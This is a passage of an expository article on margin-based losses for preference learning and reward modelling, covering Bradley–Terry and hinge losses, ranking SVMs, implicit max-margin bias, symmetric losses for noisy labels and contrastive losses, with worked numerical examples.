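# Maximum-margin, contrastive and asymmetric margin losses for learning from preferences

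## Scores, comparisons and the two meanings of margin

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that fits a model to judgements about which of several things is better. In the simplest case, a person reads a question and two candidate answers and picks one. A learning algorithm uses many such choices to fit a reward function, which assigns a numerical score to any response in any situation, including responses that nobody has judged. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the examples. A margin loss penalises the model when the preferred response does not outscore the other by a set amount, even if the order is already right.

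The learned score stands in for a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. In reinforcement learning, a policy (the system that acts or writes) receives rewards from its environment and learns to do what earns more reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward model as taking the environment's place. The scores can also be used after training, to rank several candidate responses from the policy and pick the best one. A response may be a text or a robot's trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions it goes through. Some tasks don't need a learned score, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives story-writing as a task where no such check exists for creativity, pace or plot.

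Comparisons can reveal differences that ratings are too coarse to record. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each response on five-point scales and then compare the two. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. But comparisons don't show the absolute quality of either response, since a person who prefers one answer to another may think both are excellent or both poor.

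### The pair, the gap and the margin

A training example has three parts, (x, y⁺, y⁻): the situation x, the preferred response y⁺ and the dispreferred response y⁻. The reward function r gives each response a score, and the gap is the difference between them:

Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Two responses to one prompt, A and B, might have scores of 1.2 and 0.7. If the annotator prefers A, then Δ = 0.5, and the positive sign means the scores put the pair in the right order. If the annotator prefers B, the same scores give Δ = −0.5.

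The margin, m, is the gap that the loss requires. It is set by the designer of the loss or by a rule applied to the data, whereas the actual gap comes from the model. With m = 1, the scores for A and B are in the right order, but the gap between them is 0.5 too small.

Researchers use the word "margin" for both the gap between two scores, Δ, and the gap that the loss demands. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, calls Δ the margin. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), the "DPO margin" is also a gap, between scores derived from a language model's own probabilities. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library that trains language models, the margin is the demanded amount, which the user supplies as an extra column in the dataset. Lambert uses both meanings in one chapter, first for a term that the loss subtracts from the gap and later for the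 "reward margin" that readers should watch grow during training. Researchers who report that the margin rose during training therefore nearly always mean the gap, while those who advise using a larger margin mean the demanded amount.

### From scores to probabilities

The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each item i has a positive strength γᵢ, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

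P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a learning algorithm, so it is common to write γᵢ = e^(rᵢ) and let the score rᵢ be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(rᵢ) leaves

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In the example, A has strength e^1.2 ≈ 3.32 and B has e^0.7 ≈ 2.01. A's share is 3.32/5.33, or about 0.62, and σ(0.5) gives the same figure.

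To fit the scores, the algorithm looks for those that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then contributes the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

The loss is about 0.47 at Δ = 0.5, 0.69 when the scores tie, and 0.97 at Δ = −0.5. Lambert explains that the reward function for language models is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number. The same network scores both responses, and the loss depends on the difference between their scores.

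The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), includes the margin m explicitly. With m = 1, the example's gap of Δ = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.5. Once the gap reaches m, the hinge loss is exactly zero, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss only approaches zero as the gap grows.

Both losses give every response a single score, so the gaps between responses must add up. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.3, then A must lead C by 0.8. Gaikwad's test for this is whether the gaps around any closed loop of responses sum to zero. Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, fail the test, and no choice of scores can reproduce them. Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 separate pairwise probabilities among n items, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters to describe them. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities from nine parameters. Adding a margin doesn't remove the restriction,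 because it changes how large a gap should be, but each gap is still the difference between two single scores.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons do not determine the scores completely. Suppose that someone adds to every score a constant c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The constant appears in both halves of the gap and cancels:

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = Δ

Multiplying every score by ten also keeps each pair in the same order but makes the gaps ten times larger. The table shows both changes applied to the example, with A as the preferred response and a hinge margin of 1.

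| Change to the scores | A | B | Gap | Bradley–Terry probability of A | Bradley–Terry loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Add 100 | 101.2 | 100.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 10 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 |

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt is mostly harmless, because a policy that chooses among responses to that prompt still makes the same choice. Statisticians who want a unique answer require the scores to sum to zero. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that the data can determine the difference between two items exactly, but the items' own scores only up to a shift. A response that scores 1.2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 0.9 on another, because the comparisons were all made within prompts and each prompt has its own free constant.

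Scale matters more for margins. In the last row of the table the hinge loss has fallen to zero, although the model has learned nothing new about A and B. The algebra makes the point in general:

max(0, m − Δ) = m · max(0, 1 − Δ/m)

Requiring a gap of 3 between scores is equivalent to dividing the scores by 3, requiring a gap of 1, and multiplying the whole loss by 3. If nothing limits the size of the scores, a single margin shared by all pairs therefore does little more than set their units. Margins that vary from pair to pair still have some meaning, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the ratios between margins. A pair with m = 3 still needs three times the gap of a pair with m = 1.

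In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying scores of 1.2 and 0.7 by 10 raises the chance that A wins from 62% to more than 99%. The scale matters because the model assumes a fixed amount of noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a broader model by assuming that the noise in a comparison follows a logistic distribution with scale 1. If the noise scale can vary too, the scale of the scores is ambiguous again. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) divides the scores by a temperature τ and shows that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same number changes no choice probability. Scores of 12 and 7 at temperature 10, for example, again give A a 62% chance. The paper resolves the ambiguity by making the weights sum to one, after which sufficiently varied comparisons can determine the weights and temperature separately.

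Disagreement among annotators can also determine the scale of the scores. If 62 of 100 people prefer A, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of Δ = log(62/38) ≈ 0.49, and a larger gap raises it. If all 100 prefer A, every increase in the gap lowers the loss, so there is no best value. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for losses that also learn thresholds, the cut points on the gap that separate one strength of preference from the next. Once every training example falls in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by any number above one lowers the loss further, towards zero. They therefore penalize large thresholds.

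For a linear reward function, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ lists measured features of the response and w their weights, dividing the smallest gap in the data by the length of w gives the geometric margin. Multiplying w by ten multiplies both the gap and the length by ten, so their ratio does not change. A neural network has no single weight vector to divide by in this way, and the scale of its scores depends on penalties, constraints and how long training runs. A margin of 1 in one experiment therefore cannot be compared with a margin of 3 in another without knowing how widely the scores spread in each.

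### Grades

Many datasets also record how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. A label of this kind is a grade. In the HelpSteer2 data of Wang and colleagues, annotators chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" for either response, or declared neither response valid. The resulting scale runs from −3 to +3. Their negative numbers favour the first response, while Afsharrad and colleagues define positive grades as favouring it, so anyone who combines data and code from different groups has to check the sign. With the second convention the scale reads:

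| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +3 | First response much better |
| +2 | First response better |
| +1 | First response slightly better |
| 0 | No clear preference |
| −1 | Second response slightly better |
| −2 | Second response better |
| −3 | Second response much better |

Annotators could not rate a pair as a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage them from avoiding a choice. Zeros came from averaging the three most similar judgements on each pair and rounding the result. For example, judgements of −1, −1 and 1 average to about −0.33, which rounds to 0. Pairs with a score of 0 made up 22% of the samples, and the researchers left them out of reward-model training. Zeros are handled the same way in the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, which has more than 40,000 samples. A zero in these data often means that the annotators disagreed, rather than that all three found the responses equally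 good.

People find it hard to agree on grades. In HelpSteer2, the raw labels had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa rose to 0.878 after the team dropped outlying judgements, pairs with wide disagreement and pairs that averaged to zero. Some of that rise is automatic, since the filter removes disagreements that kappa counts.

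A grade also has no fixed size. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one vendor most often called a response "better", while scores from another vendor's annotators, who judged the multilingual prompts, clustered around zero. The team suggests that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. Either way, grades put preferences in order of strength but don't measure the distances between them, so the step from "slightly better" to "better" need not match the step from "better" to "much better". Converting grades into margins requires choosing or learning those distances. If "better" stands for m = 2, for example, the gap of 0.5 between A and B is 1.5 below the margin.

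### Two senses of "asymmetric margin"

The phrase "asymmetric margin" has no agreed definition. In ordinary classification, *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (2010) studies "uneven margin losses", which treat two classes differently, often because one has far more examples. *An Asymmetric Contrastive Loss for Handling Imbalanced Datasets* (2022) describes a loss that subtracts a margin from the predicted probability of each negative label. A larger margin makes this loss more lenient, the opposite of its effect in a hinge loss. In preference learning, the phrase has two distinct uses.

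One kind of asymmetry depends on the direction of preference. The loss requires different leads, m₁ when the first response wins and m₂ when the second wins. If m₁ = 0.4 and m₂ = 0.8, a winning response with a lead of 0.5 meets the margin if it appeared first but falls 0.3 short if it appeared second. Afsharrad and colleagues learn separate thresholds for the two directions because annotators may be more cautious about strongly endorsing a response than about strongly criticising one. The order of presentation could matter too. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though Wang and colleagues could not tell whether people favoured what they had read last or stronger models had written more of the second responses. Modelling such effects requires a record of which response came first, which a dataset that stores only "preferred" and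 "dispreferred" lacks.

The other is asymmetry by side of the pair, in which the loss treats the preferred response differently from the dispreferred one, whichever ranks first. *SLIME* (2026), a method for training language models on comparisons, has one term that raises the probability of the preferred response and another that stops the word fragments of the dispreferred response from becoming too improbable. A loss can also use each score separately and still treat the two sides equally. *BPO* (2025) replaces the gap between the two scores, x₁ − x₂, with min(x₁, −x₂), which is positive only if the preferred response scores above zero and the dispreferred one below it. For A and B this gives min(1.2, −0.7) = −0.7, which is negative even though the pair is in the right order. Subtracting 0.95 from both scores leaves the gap at 0.5 but raises the new quantity to 0.25. Adding a constant to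 both scores is therefore no longer harmless, and the scores need a meaningful zero. Methods of this type usually get one from a fixed reference model, with zero meaning that the trained model gives the response the same probability as the reference.

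## Hinge or logistic loss on a pair

The hinge loss is zero once the score gap between the preferred and rejected items reaches the margin, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the logistic loss applied to that gap, keeps decreasing toward zero as the gap grows. This difference determines which pairs influence the learned score and how much harm a wrong label does.

### The ranking support vector machine

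The hinge loss came to preference learning from the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (2000), in *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression*, adapted the method to ordered data. Their earlier conference paper, *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, proves that the number of pairs a ranking misorders equals, up to a constant factor, the number of errors a classifier makes on the pairs. Learning to rank therefore becomes ordinary classification, with each pair as one example.

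For a linear reward function r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), a single vector describes the pair:

d = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻), so that Δ = w · d

The weights w order every pair correctly if w · d > 0 for every d. If one such w exists, so do infinitely many others, and the SVM picks the one with the largest geometric margin. Rescaling w so that the smallest gap is 1 makes the geometric margin 1/‖w‖, and the largest margin then belongs to the shortest vector:

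minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w · d ≥ 1 for every pair

For example, the preferred response in one pair might be two units better on the first feature only, and in another pair one unit better on the second feature only. The differences are then (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the constraints are 2w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest vector that meets them is w = (0.5, 1). Both gaps equal 1 and the length of w is √1.25 ≈ 1.118, so both pairs have a geometric margin of 0.894. A simpler method would average the two differences, which points w in the direction (2, 1) and gives geometric margins of 1.79 and 0.447. Averaging favours the pair with the larger difference and leaves the other with half the margin that the SVM gives it.

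A third pair with d = (3, 3) would change the average direction to (5, 4) but not the SVM's solution, because w = (0.5, 1) already gives that pair a gap of 4.5. Only the pairs exactly at the margin, called support vectors, determine w.

The constraints can also contradict each other. If a second annotator reverses the judgement on the first pair, the data contain both (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and no w gives both a positive gap. The SVM therefore allows each pair a shortfall ξ ≥ 0, called slack, and charges for it at a rate C:

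minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ subject to w · d ≥ 1 − ξ

The smallest allowed slack for any pair is max(0, 1 − w · d), which is the hinge loss with m = 1. The ranking SVM therefore minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of w.

The value of C matters even when no labels conflict. For the original two pairs, any C of 1 or more gives the maximum-margin answer, (0.5, 1). At C = 0.5 the answer is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves the second pair half a unit short of the required margin. At C = 0.25 or below, the answer is (2C, C), which points along the average direction (2, 1), so a heavily penalised SVM averages the pairs.

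Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, applied the same formula to search results. Suppose a user clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 in a list. If the user reads from the top, they have probably passed over link 2 before choosing link 3, and links 2, 4, 5 and 6 before choosing link 7. Joachims turned each of these preferences into a pair. He didn't treat the clicked links as good in absolute terms, since a better page might lie further down, unseen. He also explained that minimising the number of misordered pairs is NP-hard for linear scores, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The SVM therefore minimises the total slack, which is a convex upper bound on that number because every misordered pair has slack above 1.

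Herbrich and colleagues' conference paper justifies a large margin with a bound. For a score that orders every training pair correctly, the bound limits how often it will misorder new pairs, and the limit tightens as the smallest training gap grows. A score that keeps objects well apart is less likely to have fitted the data by luck, because few sets of objects can be arranged in every possible order with such wide gaps. The paper's experiments support learning from order more than they support the margin itself. On artificial data with five grades, the pairwise method needed fewer examples than an SVM that treated the grades as unrelated classes, but performed about as well as SVM regression. All three methods had the same penalty on the length of w.

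### Loss and slope

Gradient descent changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss, so the slopes are more useful than the loss values for understanding training. With m = 1, the two losses compare as follows.

| Gap Δ | Hinge loss | Hinge slope | Logistic loss | Logistic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6 | −1 | 5.007 | −0.993 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.474 | −0.378 |
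| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | −0.007 |

At a gap of 0.5 the two losses are nearly equal, but the hinge gradient is more than two and a half times as large as the logistic one, so it pushes the scores apart harder. At a gap of 2 the hinge gradient is zero, while the logistic gradient is still about an eighth of its maximum size. The logistic slope is −σ(−Δ), which is minus the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the wrong answer. A pair's influence therefore fades as the model becomes more confident in the right answer.

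A single formula connects the two losses. The softened hinge is

(1/κ) log(1 + exp(κ(m − Δ)))

where κ controls how sharp the corner is. With κ = 1 and m = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry loss. Keeping κ = 1 and raising m puts a margin inside the logistic loss, which is the usual way to use strength labels. To see what happens as κ grows, rewrite the formula as

max(0, m − Δ) + (1/κ) log(1 + exp(−κ|m − Δ|))

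The first part is the ordinary hinge. The remainder is at most (log 2)/κ, its value at Δ = m, so it vanishes as κ grows. For m = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the softened loss is 0.974 at κ = 1, 0.516 at κ = 5 and 0.500 at κ = 20. The corresponding slopes are −0.62, −0.92 and almost exactly −1. A designer who wants a margin without a sharp corner can therefore use κ to set how closely the loss approximates the hinge. The scores in any of these formulas may come from a linear function, a neural network or a language model's own probabilities.

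### What each loss recovers when annotators disagree

Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers A to B, and the model can set the gap Δ = r(A) − r(B) freely. The average logistic loss is

p log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^Δ)

The expected logistic loss on a pair has slope σ(Δ) − p, where Δ is A's score minus B's and p is the probability that A is preferred. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = p, so the best gap Δ is the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)). That gap is 0.85 if 70% of people prefer A and 0.20 if 55% do.

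The average hinge loss with m = 1 is

p max(0, 1 − Δ) + (1 − p) max(0, 1 + Δ)

Both terms are active when Δ is between −1 and 1, and they add up to 1 − (2p − 1)Δ, which falls as Δ grows if p is above one half. Beyond Δ = 1, the majority's term is zero and the minority's term keeps rising, so the minimum is at Δ = 1 whether the majority is 55% or 70%. At exactly 50%, every gap from −1 to 1 gives the same loss. The gap that minimizes the hinge loss therefore shows which response the majority prefers, but not how large the majority is. A larger m would raise the gap equally for both majorities, so the gap still wouldn't distinguish them.

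This doesn't matter if the scores are only used to choose between A and B. But a policy that balances reward against other goals, such as staying close to a reference model, will give a narrow preference the same weight as a strong one.

These minima also assume that each pair's gap can move independently. When a majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the three gaps cannot all be 1, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two.

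### How gradient descent finds the maximum margin

The ranking SVM reaches the maximum margin because its objective includes the length of w. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that w converges to the same direction under gradient descent on the plain logistic loss, which has neither a margin nor a penalty. This is an example of implicit bias, in which the training procedure determines which of the many solutions that fit the data is reached.

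The theorem has several conditions. Some w must order all the training pairs correctly, which makes the data linearly separable. The score must be linear, without an intercept, and the loss must be smooth, decreasing and exponential in its tail, as the logistic loss is. The steps must be of fixed size and small enough, but training may start anywhere. The condition on the intercept costs nothing in preference learning, since an intercept cancels in the gap. Under these conditions, the weights after t steps are

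w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the SVM solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The weights never settle, because on separable data longer weights always lower the loss. Their direction does settle, and it is the direction of ŵ.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once all the gaps are large, each pair moves w along its difference vector with a weight of about e^(−Δ). A pair with a gap of 5 then has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 10. The pairs with the smallest gaps account for nearly all the movement, so w becomes a combination of their difference vectors, as in the SVM.

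The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 1) allow an exact calculation. Take the loss e^(−Δ), which has the same tail as the logistic loss, start at w = 0, and make the steps so small that training is continuous. The solution after time t is

w₁ = ½ log(1 + 4t), w₂ = log(1 + t)

| Training time | w | Loss | Smallest geometric margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.69) | 0.7 | 0.653 |
| 100 | (3.00, 4.62) | 0.012 | 0.839 |
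| 1,000,000 | (7.60, 13.82) | 0.000001 | 0.876 |
| Limit | direction (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.894 |

At the start, w moves along the average direction, (2, 1), then turns slowly towards (0.5, 1). Between time 100 and time 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of 10,000, but the margin grows by only 0.037. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern in general, with late training mostly lengthening the weight vector and turning it only a little. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss shrinks as 1/t, while the distance from the maximum margin shrinks only as 1/log t.

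The hinge loss lacks this drift. If training starts from w = (3, 1), the two gaps are 6 and 1, so the hinge loss with m = 1 is already zero and the weights do not change. The smallest geometric margin stays at 0.316, whereas the logistic loss would eventually raise it to 0.894. The hinge loss is therefore a maximum-margin method only when combined with a penalty or limit on the size of the weights, which researchers who add a hinge to a neural network may not include.

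The loss's tail and the optimiser both affect whether training finds the maximum-margin direction. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that losses with much heavier tails do not lead to it. They also found that larger steps, which compensate for the vanishing gradients, speed up convergence for the exponential loss. In an example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, had still not found the maximum-margin direction after two million passes through the data. Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers only special cases of multilayer neural networks, such as training one layer while the features beneath it stay fixed.

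*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, uses the theorem to explain why logistic regression can predict well on new data even though many other solutions fit the training set equally well. Standard bounds on test error are lower for classifiers with large margins, and gradient descent finds one. Evidence from neural networks is consistent with this account but doesn't isolate the margin as the cause. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because misclassified images add more to it as the weights grow.

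They advise deciding when to stop training by watching the held-out error, which for a reward function is the share of misordered pairs. This is sound if the scores only have to rank responses. If anyone reads σ(Δ) as a probability, the rising loss is a defect, because the model has become more confident about the pairs it gets wrong.

The theorem also qualifies the logistic loss's advantage over the hinge. A 70% preference produces a gap of 0.85 only if the data contain both verdicts on the same pair, or on pairs that the model cannot tell apart, which makes the data non-separable. Many datasets hold a single verdict per pair, and a flexible model can fit every verdict. The gap then keeps growing whether 55% or 99% of people would have agreed with the verdict, and its size depends on the features and the length of training rather than the strength of the preference.

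### Wrong labels and symmetric losses

Suppose the model correctly scores A five points above B, but an annotator has mistakenly recorded B as the winner. The gap is −5, so the hinge loss is 6 and the logistic loss is 5.007. Both losses keep growing as the model scores A further above B. Under the logistic loss, this one wrong label has as large a gradient with respect to the gap as 148 correctly labelled pairs with a gap of 5 combined. Every convex decreasing loss has a similar problem, because its slope cannot flatten as the gap becomes more negative, so the loss cannot level off for badly misordered pairs.

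Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that, for some perfectly separable datasets, training a linear score with any of the usual convex losses can produce a classifier no better than guessing if labels are randomly flipped at any rate above zero. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes the two ways around this result. One is to use a flexible enough score and enough data. The ordinary losses then recover the right answer, because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones in every region. The other is to change the loss, which is necessary if the score is restricted.

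A symmetric loss satisfies

ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) = K

for some constant K. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the expected loss on a pair is

(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(Δ) + εK

If ε is below one half, the noise multiplies the clean loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the same reward function still has the lowest loss. With 30% of labels flipped, for instance, the difference in loss between any two reward functions shrinks to 40% of its clean value but keeps its sign.

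The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^Δ), is symmetric because σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) add up to 1. It levels off at 1 for badly misordered pairs, so a wrong label can add at most 1 to the loss. The ramp loss, which is also symmetric, falls linearly from 1 to 0 between Δ = −1 and Δ = 1 and is flat elsewhere. The hinge with m = 1 is symmetric only between −1 and 1, where ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) equals 2, and the sum grows beyond that range.

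van Rooyen and colleagues proved that only one convex loss is symmetric, apart from changes of scale and constant terms. It is 1 − Δ, the "unhinged" loss, which continues below zero instead of stopping at the margin. Its solution needs a limit on the length of w, and for preference pairs it points along the average of the difference vectors. In the example with (2, 0) and (0, 1), that is again the direction (2, 1), with a smallest geometric margin of 0.447. They also proved that a heavily penalised SVM gives the same solution, as the example did at C = 0.25. Averaging gives up some margin but is stable, since random flips shorten the average difference without turning it, at least in expectation. A maximum-margin solution depends on its few closest pairs, and a wrong label among them can turn it.

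Symmetric losses also have drawbacks. The average sigmoid loss keeps falling as Δ grows whether the majority is 55% or 70%, so it reflects the strength of a preference even less than the hinge loss does. It also provides little correction when the model gets a correctly labelled pair badly wrong, because its slope at Δ = −5 is only −0.0066. The loss on that pair alone does not indicate whether the annotator or the model made the mistake.

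The overview *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) traces the argument for symmetric losses back to plain error counts. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) extended the argument to ranking, measured by the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. With losses that aren't symmetric, label noise adds terms to that calculation, which can shift the solution.

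Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, brought the idea to preference data. Their noise model has two error rates: εₚ when the first response is truly better, and εₙ when the second is. They state that this asymmetric noise is equivalent to symmetric noise with the single rate

πεₚ + (1 − π)εₙ

where π is the share of pairs in which the first response is truly better. The argument is that swapping the two responses also swaps the label and leaves the loss unchanged, so shuffling the order of each pair mixes the two kinds of error. In their illustration, π = 0.8, εₚ = 0 and εₙ = 0.5, which gives a single rate of 0.1. They conclude that a symmetric loss ranks any two reward functions the same way on noisy labels as on clean ones.

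The equivalence holds if the responses appear in random order and the errors depend only on position, for example because annotators tend to pick whatever they read last. It fails if the errors depend on the responses themselves, as in the paper's motivating example of an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. Suppose that GPT-4's response always comes first and that this annotator mislabels half of the pairs in which the older model's response is better. A symmetric loss then has the same expected value on those pairs whatever the scores are, so the reward function learns nothing from them. Shuffling the responses afterwards does not restore the information. If the annotator mislabelled 60% of those pairs, a flexible reward function would learn the wrong order for them.

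Nishimori and colleagues then show that if a reward function puts all responses in the true order, a policy trained on it, with a penalty for straying from the reference model, earns more true reward on average than the reference does. They argue that any loss whose best gap always has the majority's sign, including the logistic loss, produces such a reward function. Their proof assumes that each pair's gap can be chosen independently of the others. Suppose that each pair is compared 100 times, and that A beats B 51 times, A beats C 51 times, and B beats C 99 times. The majority order is A, B, C, but the logistic loss scores B above A, because its best scores reproduce each response's total number of wins, and B wins 148 of its 200 comparisons while A wins 102. The sigmoid and ramp losses avoid this error if nothing limits the size of the scores, since all three gaps can be large at once.

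In their first experiment, the team paired images of handwritten digits and treated the digit as the true reward. They drew 10,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, flipped a share of them at random and trained a small neural network. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
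|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The ramp and sigmoid losses perform best even without added label flips, perhaps because the labels were already noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an item with a score of 2 beats an item with a score of 1 only 73% of the time. The unhinged loss has the same theoretical protection against label noise as the other symmetric losses, but it is 12 points behind the logistic loss before any flips are added, so symmetry alone does not ensure good performance.

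Differences were smaller in the language-model experiment. The team trained a three-billion-parameter model directly on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, and another language model judged its answers against reference answers. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the sigmoid loss beat the reference answers 82.1% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, against 79.6% with the logistic loss. On UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, the figures were 60.7% and 55.5%. A mixture of the two losses reached 81.2% on the Anthropic data and 58.4% on UltraFeedback. These averages are over ten random seeds that varied the generated answers, so the significance tests may understate how much the results would change between training runs.

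Randomly flipped labels are also easier to handle than the noise found in practice. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that annotators are more likely to make mistakes when two responses are similar, but their guarantee assumes that the error rate is the same for every pair.

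## How pairwise margin losses relate to contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in space, so that matching items lie closer together than other items. It often needs no human labels. For example, it can treat two crops of one photograph as a match and crops of different photographs as non-matches. Some contrastive losses are the same functions as the hinge and Bradley–Terry losses in different notation. Researchers have also used methods for choosing training examples from contrastive learning in preference learning, where the methods have different risks.

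### Three contrastive losses

Raia Hadsell, Sumit Chopra and Yann LeCun published the pair loss in 2006. It takes two items at a time and depends on the distance d between their embeddings:

matching pair: ½d²

non-matching pair: ½ max(0, m − d)²

The loss pulls a matching pair together until the two embeddings coincide, but pushes a non-matching pair apart only until the distance reaches m. With m = 1 and a distance of 1.2, the loss is 0.72 for a matching pair and zero for a non-matching pair. Pushing non-matching pairs apart is necessary because a network trained only to pull matching pairs together could give every item the same embedding. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) gives this trivial solution as a reason to use a contrastive loss instead of squared error.

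The triplet loss compares two distances. It takes an anchor a, a positive p that matches the anchor and a negative n that does not:

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) used the triplet loss for face recognition, with two photographs of one person and a third of somebody else. They based it on large margin nearest neighbour, an earlier method that transforms the data so that an item's nearest neighbours belong to its own class and items of other classes lie further away by a margin. The pair loss draws all photographs of a person towards a single point, whereas the triplet loss lets them spread out as long as other people's photographs are further away. Schroff and colleagues preferred the triplet loss for that reason, but they did not test the two losses against each other.

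FaceNet uses the squared distance between embeddings and fixes every embedding's length at one, so the squared distance can only range from 0 to 4. Its margin of 0.2 is therefore always one twentieth of the largest possible value, whereas unbounded scores have no largest difference to compare a margin with.

InfoNCE compares the positive with many negatives at once. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it for learning from speech, images and text. In its current form the loss is

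−log [ e^(s(a,p)/τ) / (e^(s(a,p)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(s(a,nᵢ)/τ)) ]

where s measures similarity and τ is a temperature. The fraction is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is lowest when the positive gets nearly all the probability. The name refers to noise-contrastive estimation, an older method. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains the difference: the older method judges each item separately as positive or negative, while InfoNCE picks the positive out of a set.

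*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) defines s as cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so the temperature τ sets the scale of the scores. With one negative and τ = 1, the loss cannot fall below 0.127, because the gap between the two scaled scores cannot exceed 2. With τ = 0.1, the largest gap is 20 and the lowest possible loss is about two billionths.

### The same losses in preference notation

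To turn the triplet loss into a preference loss, take the prompt x as the anchor and let the score be minus the distance, r(x, y) = −d(x, y). The gap is then Δ = d(x, y⁻) − d(x, y⁺), and

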